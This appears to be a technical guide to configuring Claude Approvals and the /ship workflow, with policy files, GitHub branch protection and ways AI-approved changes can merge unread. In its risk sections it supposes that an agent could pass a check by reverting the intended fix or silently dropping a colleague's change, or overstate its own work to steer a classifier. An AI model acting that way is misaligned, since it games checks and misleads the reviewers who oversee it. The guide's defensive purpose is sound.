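When `/ship` opens a new pull request in a repository with automatic reviews, the same commit may get two reviews. The command skips its own review only if Code Review has already finished, which is unlikely within minutes of the pull request opening. If this happens often, the team could put the repository in Manual mode and request Code Review only for the final version.

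`/code-review ultra` is an exception, because Anthropic can bill its cloud review separately from the plan.

### What can go wrong

`/ship` can include unwanted files in the commit. It behaves as if the developer had run `git add -A`, which stages every changed, new or deleted file that `.gitignore` doesn't exclude. A half-finished experiment or an exported customer list could end up in the pull request. Osmani documents this problem and says it sometimes surprises people.

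He recommends running `git status` first to list the pending files. Developers can then add the ones that should never be in the repository to `.gitignore`, and set other unfinished work aside with `git stash -u`. The filter for secrets goes by file names, so it would probably miss a password pasted into `notes.txt`. If a password does reach GitHub, the developer has to change it, because deleting the file leaves the password in the old commit.

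**Repeated fixes could add cost.** This risk is inferred from how the agents work together. If a test fails at random about one time in three, PR Steward may respond to each failure with another change, and each push runs the test again. In a repository that reviews every push, ten attempts would add ten reviews, or $150 to $250 at the March average, plus PR Steward's own tokens.

`@claude stop` ends the attempts, unless they come from a watch in the developer's session, in which case `/ship stop` ends them. Repairing or removing the unreliable test prevents the problem from recurring. Until then, the repository should keep PR Steward in Manual mode and run Code Review only once per pull request.

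**A fix could pass the check but change the code's intended behavior.** This is also inferred, and it is the most serious of the three. In the tax example, PR Steward could make the failing test pass by restoring the old rounding. All checks would pass, but the pull request would no longer contain the correction it was opened to make. Similarly, the agent could resolve a merge conflict by keeping one side's version and dropping a colleague's change that no test covers.

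More CI runs won't reveal the mistake, because the old test passes with the old behavior. The developer should state the intended result in the pull request's description, with an example such as "three items at $1.05 should be taxed 25 cents". A person then has to read PR Steward's commit and compare it with that description. Any edit to an existing test deserves particular attention, since it can either be the correct fix or hide a bug. CODEOWNERS can require the payments team to approve changes to the billing tests as well as the billing code.

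Some smaller problems are likely when people and agents share a branch. The causes and remedies in the table below are inferred unless marked otherwise.

| Problem | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Git rejects the developer's push | PR Steward has pushed a commit that the developer doesn't have locally | Pull the branch, read the new commit, then push again |
| Two different fixes appear for one failure | PR Steward and a `/ship` watch are working on the same pull request | Stop one of them |
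| `/ship` ignores a bot's comments | It doesn't read other bots by default (documented) | Run it again with `+` and the bot's name |
| `/rewind` doesn't undo the edits from `/code-review --fix` | The review ran in the background (documented) | Commit before using `--fix`, so that Git can restore the earlier version |

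## Writing an approval policy and enforcing it in GitHub

Osmani writes that a team decides what can merge through its branch protections and, if it has one, its policy file. If the two don't match, a change that no one has read can reach `main`.

### How Claude Approvals evaluates a pull request

Anthropic's documentation describes the evaluation as a short sequence:

1. Approvals reads the policy on the default branch. A developer who loosens the policy in a pull request therefore gains nothing from it until that pull request has merged.
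2. It finds the rules that apply to the change. If no rule covers a file, Claude gives no approval for it, according to Cornelißen.
3. It takes the strictest of those rules.
4. It counts the approvals given so far.
5. It posts the Claude Approvals check and a comment with the reasons. If every applicable rule allows it, it also posts an approving review, which appears under the name `claude[bot]`.

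*Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026) notes, based on the same documentation, that pull requests into other branches normally get no check. So a team that merges into release branches needs GitHub's own rules for those branches.

### A policy with one rule

The smallest useful policy has a single rule that covers the whole repository. This one follows the structure of Anthropic's first example:

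```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "A colleague reads each change before it merges."
    paths: ["**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

| Field | What it does here | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| `mode` | Reports what the policy would decide and approves nothing | `enforce` puts the policy into effect |
| `purpose` | Tells readers why the rule exists | Any text |
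| `paths` | Matches every file | Particular files or folders |
| `claude`, in the verdict | Lets Claude comment but not approve | `approves`, `blocks` |
| `seats`, in the verdict | Asks for two people | Another number, or a list that says who counts |
| `advisory` | Keeps automatic Code Reviews running | Can be left out |

The `mode` field is easy to misread. If the line is missing, Approvals enforces the policy, so leaving it out is not the cautious choice.

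An approval seat is one approval that a rule requires. By default, the author of the pull request fills one seat without approving anything, so `seats: 2` requires approval from one colleague, which is the arrangement most teams already have. The check may therefore show "1/2" before any colleague has opened the diff.

### Conditions

A rule can also depend on a condition in an `if` or `override` field, according to *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (2026), a critical guide on Daine Mawer's software engineering blog. Some conditions check facts about the pull request: `pr/diff_lines` is the number of changed lines, `pr/authors` is who wrote the change, and `pr/base` is the branch it would merge into. The online shop could use `pr/diff_lines` to ask for a second person on any change over 300 lines. Checking these facts doesn't rely on a model's judgment, but a developer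 can still avoid the limit by splitting a 400-line change in two.

Other conditions depend on a classifier's answer. A team can write its own classifiers in plain language, such as one that checks whether a change affects how customers log in, and store them in `.claude/classifiers/`. The condition `claude/code_review = pass` uses Code Review's result in the same way. Code Review's check on GitHub is always neutral, so this condition is one of the few ways to make its findings affect whether a change can merge.

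No condition can read CI results, so CI has to remain a required check of its own.

Classifiers have a weakness that facts don't, because they read text the pull request's author wrote. Anthropic warns, in a passage Mawer quotes, that this text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so reduce the approval the pull request needs. A code comment claiming that a change only renames a variable might be enough. This can happen without malice, since a coding agent may describe its own work too confidently. Anthropic recommends requiring a person's approval for changes to important paths, through a rule that uses no classifier.

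### A policy for three kinds of file

The shop keeps its help pages in `docs/`, its ordinary code in `src/` and its billing code in `billing/`. It wants Claude to approve changes to the help pages, one colleague to approve changes to ordinary code, and two to approve changes to billing:

```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Claude may approve edits to the help pages."
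    paths: ["docs/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

  - purpose: "One colleague reads code and anything that steers it."
    paths: ["src/**", ".github/**", "package.json",
            "CLAUDE.md", "AGENTS.md", ".mcp.json"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
    advisory: [claude/code_review]

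  - purpose: "Two colleagues read billing code."
    paths: ["billing/**"]
    verdict:
      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 2, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The longer form of `seats` comes from Anthropic's policy reference, as Cornelißen quotes it. It lets people other than the pull request's authors fill the seat. The folder patterns and the count of two are adapted from the documented examples to suit the shop.

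Now suppose the developer's tax fix changes `billing/tax.py` and a page in `docs/` that explains sales tax to customers. The help-page rule would let Claude approve without involving anyone but the author. The billing rule requires approval from two colleagues and doesn't let Claude approve. Approvals applies the stricter rule to the whole pull request, so Claude doesn't post an approving review. The check still shows that it is waiting after the first colleague approves, and the second colleague's approval satisfies the policy.

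Claude could have approved the help page if the developer had put it in its own pull request. Combining it with the billing change delays the help page but doesn't loosen the approval rules for billing, so a developer can't get around those rules by adding a harmless edit.

The billing rule accepts approval from any two colleagues. If one of them must come from the payments team, CODEOWNERS and GitHub's code-owner requirement can enforce that.

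The shop is better off listing the paths it cares about and having GitHub require one approval on every change. A change to a file the shop forgot to list then still needs an approval, which Claude can't give. A rule for `**` would also catch forgotten files, but it would match the help pages too. If it had the same verdict as the rule for ordinary code, it would be stricter than the help-page rule, and Claude would never approve anything.

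The help-page rule is acceptable in observe mode. Before enforcing it, the shop should make Claude's approval depend on Code Review, using the recipe in Anthropic's setup guide. The recipe is worth copying exactly, because a conditional rule that lets Claude approve can't by itself loosen a stricter rule that also applies. That is presumably why the `override` field exists.

### How a policy can stop automatic reviews

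Adding a policy file can reduce how many Code Reviews a team gets. When the policy covers every file a pull request changes, automatic reviews usually stop for that pull request unless a matching rule names `claude/code_review`. According to ryanvale, this happens in observe mode too.

If the shop has Code Review set to run once on every new pull request, merging a policy that covers `**` but has no `advisory` line would stop automatic reviews across the repository. If the policy covered only `docs/**`, pull requests that change only help pages would lose their reviews, but those that also change a file in `src/` would keep them. Developers may not notice in either case, because a missing review doesn't block a merge.

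The `advisory` line prevents this, but only if it is in a rule that has a verdict and matches the files in question. A policy file can therefore contain `claude/code_review` and still leave some folders without reviews. The surest test is to open a separate pull request for each folder and see whether a review starts.

The cost also depends on where the name appears. Putting it in `advisory` without specifying a review level leaves the repository's existing trigger in place. If it appears in an `if` condition, it may start a paid review when the pull request opens and again after every push, so a pull request with four later pushes could get five reviews instead of one. This is another reason to limit the condition to the help pages.

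If a team running a trial estimates the policy's cost by comparing one month's bill with the next, a drop in automatic reviews could hide what the classifiers cost.

### Four ways a change can merge unread

| How the change gets through | Setting that closes the gap |
|---|---|
| The Claude Approvals check is optional in GitHub | Make it a required check for `main`, with the policy in `enforce` mode |
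| The author fills the only approval seat | `seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]` |
| GitHub counts Claude's review as the one approval it requires | Require review from code owners, and give every important path an owner |
| A rule lets Claude approve without a Code Review | Let Claude approve only on `claude/code_review = pass` |

Making the check required has little effect while the policy is in observe mode, because the check then normally ends as neutral, which GitHub treats as passing. Enforcement therefore needs both a required check and a policy that is out of observe mode. The requirement should apply only to the default branch, because GitHub keeps a pull request waiting if a required check never arrives.

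A rule with `seats: 1` counts the author as the one person required, on the assumption that they have at least read the change. That was safe when authors wrote their own code, but Claude may have written every line of a pull request that `/ship` opened in the developer's name. If Claude also reviews and approves the change, the one person counted may never have looked at the diff. `seats: 0` is weaker still, because it lets a bot's pull request merge with no person involved. With `seats: 1`, a bot's change to the help pages should still need a person.

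Anthropic's training course recommends requiring approval from code owners, because GitHub can count a bot's review toward the required number of approvals, so that number alone doesn't keep author and approver separate. The shop could list owners for `src/` and `billing/` but not for `docs/`. Claude's review would then satisfy GitHub's single required approval for a help page, while code changes would still need a code owner's approval.

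*AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (ryanvale, 2026), written in September when GitHub's Copilot became able to approve pull requests, uses the example of a repository with two engineers and one required approval. Both engineers take the green tick to mean that the other has looked at the pull request, which is no longer certain once an AI's approval counts.

The `advisory` line keeps Code Review running, but nothing in the documented behavior makes Claude wait for the result before it approves. Cornelißen passes on Anthropic's warning about combining such a rule with auto-merge or a merge queue. With either one, the code may already be in `main` when a finding arrives five minutes after the approval.

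### The dispute over the starter policy

Anthropic's setup guide includes ready-made policies to start from, and Mawer objects to the first. Under that policy, once Code Review passes, Claude can approve and the only person required is the author.

Mawer checked this policy against a real repository and found that almost every change to an agent's instructions, a dependency or a CI workflow could have merged without any person but its author looking at it. His test measures what the policy permits in one repository, not how many harmful changes Code Review would have passed. A good reviewer might have caught most of them. But his result is a fair warning to any team that adopts a policy to guarantee human review of certain files.

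Anthropic does protect some files regardless of the policy. By Mawer's account, Approvals always wants a person on changes to:

- policy files and anything in `.claude/classifiers/`
- the `REVIEW.md` in the top folder
- `CODEOWNERS`
- `.gitattributes` and `.gitmodules`
- symlinks and submodule pointers

The first three entries determine who or what reviews a change. The others can hide a change, because `.gitattributes` can make GitHub collapse a file's diff, and a one-line edit to a submodule pointer can bring in any amount of code from another repository.

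`CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `.mcp.json` and `.github/` aren't on the list, and Anthropic tells teams not to rely on protection for unlisted files. `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` hold instructions for coding agents, `.mcp.json` connects agents to outside tools, and `.github/` normally holds the CI workflows, so a bad edit to any of them affects later changes as well as the current one. Anthropic evidently knows this about some of them, because its `/ship` command won't commit `CLAUDE.md` or anything in `.github/`. It is odd, then, that Claude may approve changes to those files. Under the second rule in the shop's policy, a colleague must review changes to all four.

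According to ryanvale, the person Approvals waits for when the policy or a classifier changes can be the author of the change. A developer could therefore merge a looser policy without Approvals requiring a colleague's approval, then use it on the next pull request. KBY Technologies advises treating the policy file as security-sensitive and putting it under code-owner review, which prevents this.

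Mawer proposes a general rule that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. If a classifier wrongly labels a change as affecting logins, a colleague spends ten minutes on an unnecessary review, but if it wrongly labels a change as routine, nobody reads the change. The starter policy breaks this rule because a pass from Code Review removes a reviewer.

The same condition on the shop's help pages doesn't break the rule. The shop has already decided that those pages don't need a second person, so requiring a pass there only makes Claude's approval harder to get. The drawback of the rule is that a team can save reviewing time only on the folders it has declared low-risk, and in many repositories those folders rarely change.

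Anthropic's main answer to such worries is to advise starting in observe mode. That prevents harm during the trial, and a team that reads the results will see which changes the starter policy would have let through. But it doesn't make the policy stricter once the team starts enforcing it, so anyone who begins with the permissive version should use the trial to find paths that need human approval.

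Critics disagree about where Claude's approval is acceptable. Cornelißen thinks it may suit documentation, typos and dependency updates. Mawer and KBY Technologies both want a person to check dependency updates. Their case is stronger, because an update to an outside library often changes one line in the diff but thousands in the product, so a reviewer who reads only the diff learns little about it. KBY Technologies also cites an engineer, quoted by The Register, whose company lets Claude read from Git but not write to it, so that developers keep the overview and decide what to change. That company would not use Approvals at all. At launch, KBY Technologies had no independent assessment of how well Claude approves code.

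### From observe mode to a required check

Before the first policy merges, the team should write down its Code Review trigger, required checks and approval rules so it can tell later what the policy changed. It should also give the policy file an owner in CODEOWNERS. If an Owner turned Approvals off during the Code Review trial, someone has to turn it back on.

The one-rule policy is a good place to start because it's hard to get wrong, and a broken policy on the default branch makes the check fail until someone repairs it. Once the one-rule policy is working, the team can propose its real rules in a second pull request. If the new file is invalid, the check fails on that pull request, before the merge.

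**Test two kinds of change.** ryanvale suggests one pull request that changes ordinary code and one that changes the policy or a classifier, with the expected outcome written down beforehand. A third that crosses two folders would test whether the strictest rule wins. Observe mode normally blocks nothing, but there are exceptions:

- A change to the policy or a classifier may have to wait for a person.
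- The check fails if such a change breaks the file, or if the policy on the default branch is unusable.
- A check titled "Withheld" doesn't pass, and its summary gives the reason.

KBY Technologies and Cornelißen both suggest comparing the policy with people's decisions for a few weeks. The pull requests to look for are those that Claude would have approved but a person sent back. An overall accuracy rate would be misleading because, as ryanvale argues, ten correct decisions about documentation don't make up for one wrong decision about permissions. Ideally, reviewers should decide before they read Claude's comment, or the comparison will partly measure how the comment influenced them.

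A trial of a few weeks provides less evidence than it may seem to. If Claude would have approved 20 pull requests and people objected to none of them, the true rate of objections could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 pull requests and no objections, the upper limit falls to 3%. Even 14% may be tolerable for help pages, where mistakes do little harm. It is far too high for billing, and the shop's policy doesn't let Claude approve billing changes whatever the trial shows.

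The team should also check whether it requires too many reviewers. If the second reviewer on billing changes has added nothing in two months, one colleague may be enough for small billing changes.

**Policy enforcement and the required check should start on the same day.** Anthropic's launch post recommends moving from observe mode to branch protection that requires the check, but doesn't give the steps in between. In `enforce` mode without a required check, Claude's approvals count in GitHub, but nothing blocks a billing change that lacks its second reviewer. It is safer to close the gaps in GitHub first, make the check required while the policy is still in observe mode, confirm that it appears on every pull request to `main`, and then change `mode` to `enforce`.

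KBY Technologies recommends recording who approved the policy and keeping a log of each approval decision. When a bad change gets through, the people on call will want to know which version of the policy applied and who approved it.

Changing the policy back to `observe` stops Claude from approving pull requests, but the charges continue because the classifiers keep running. An Owner can stop both by turning Approvals off. Before the Owner does this, the GitHub administrator should remove the required check, or every open pull request may be stuck waiting for a result that no agent will post.
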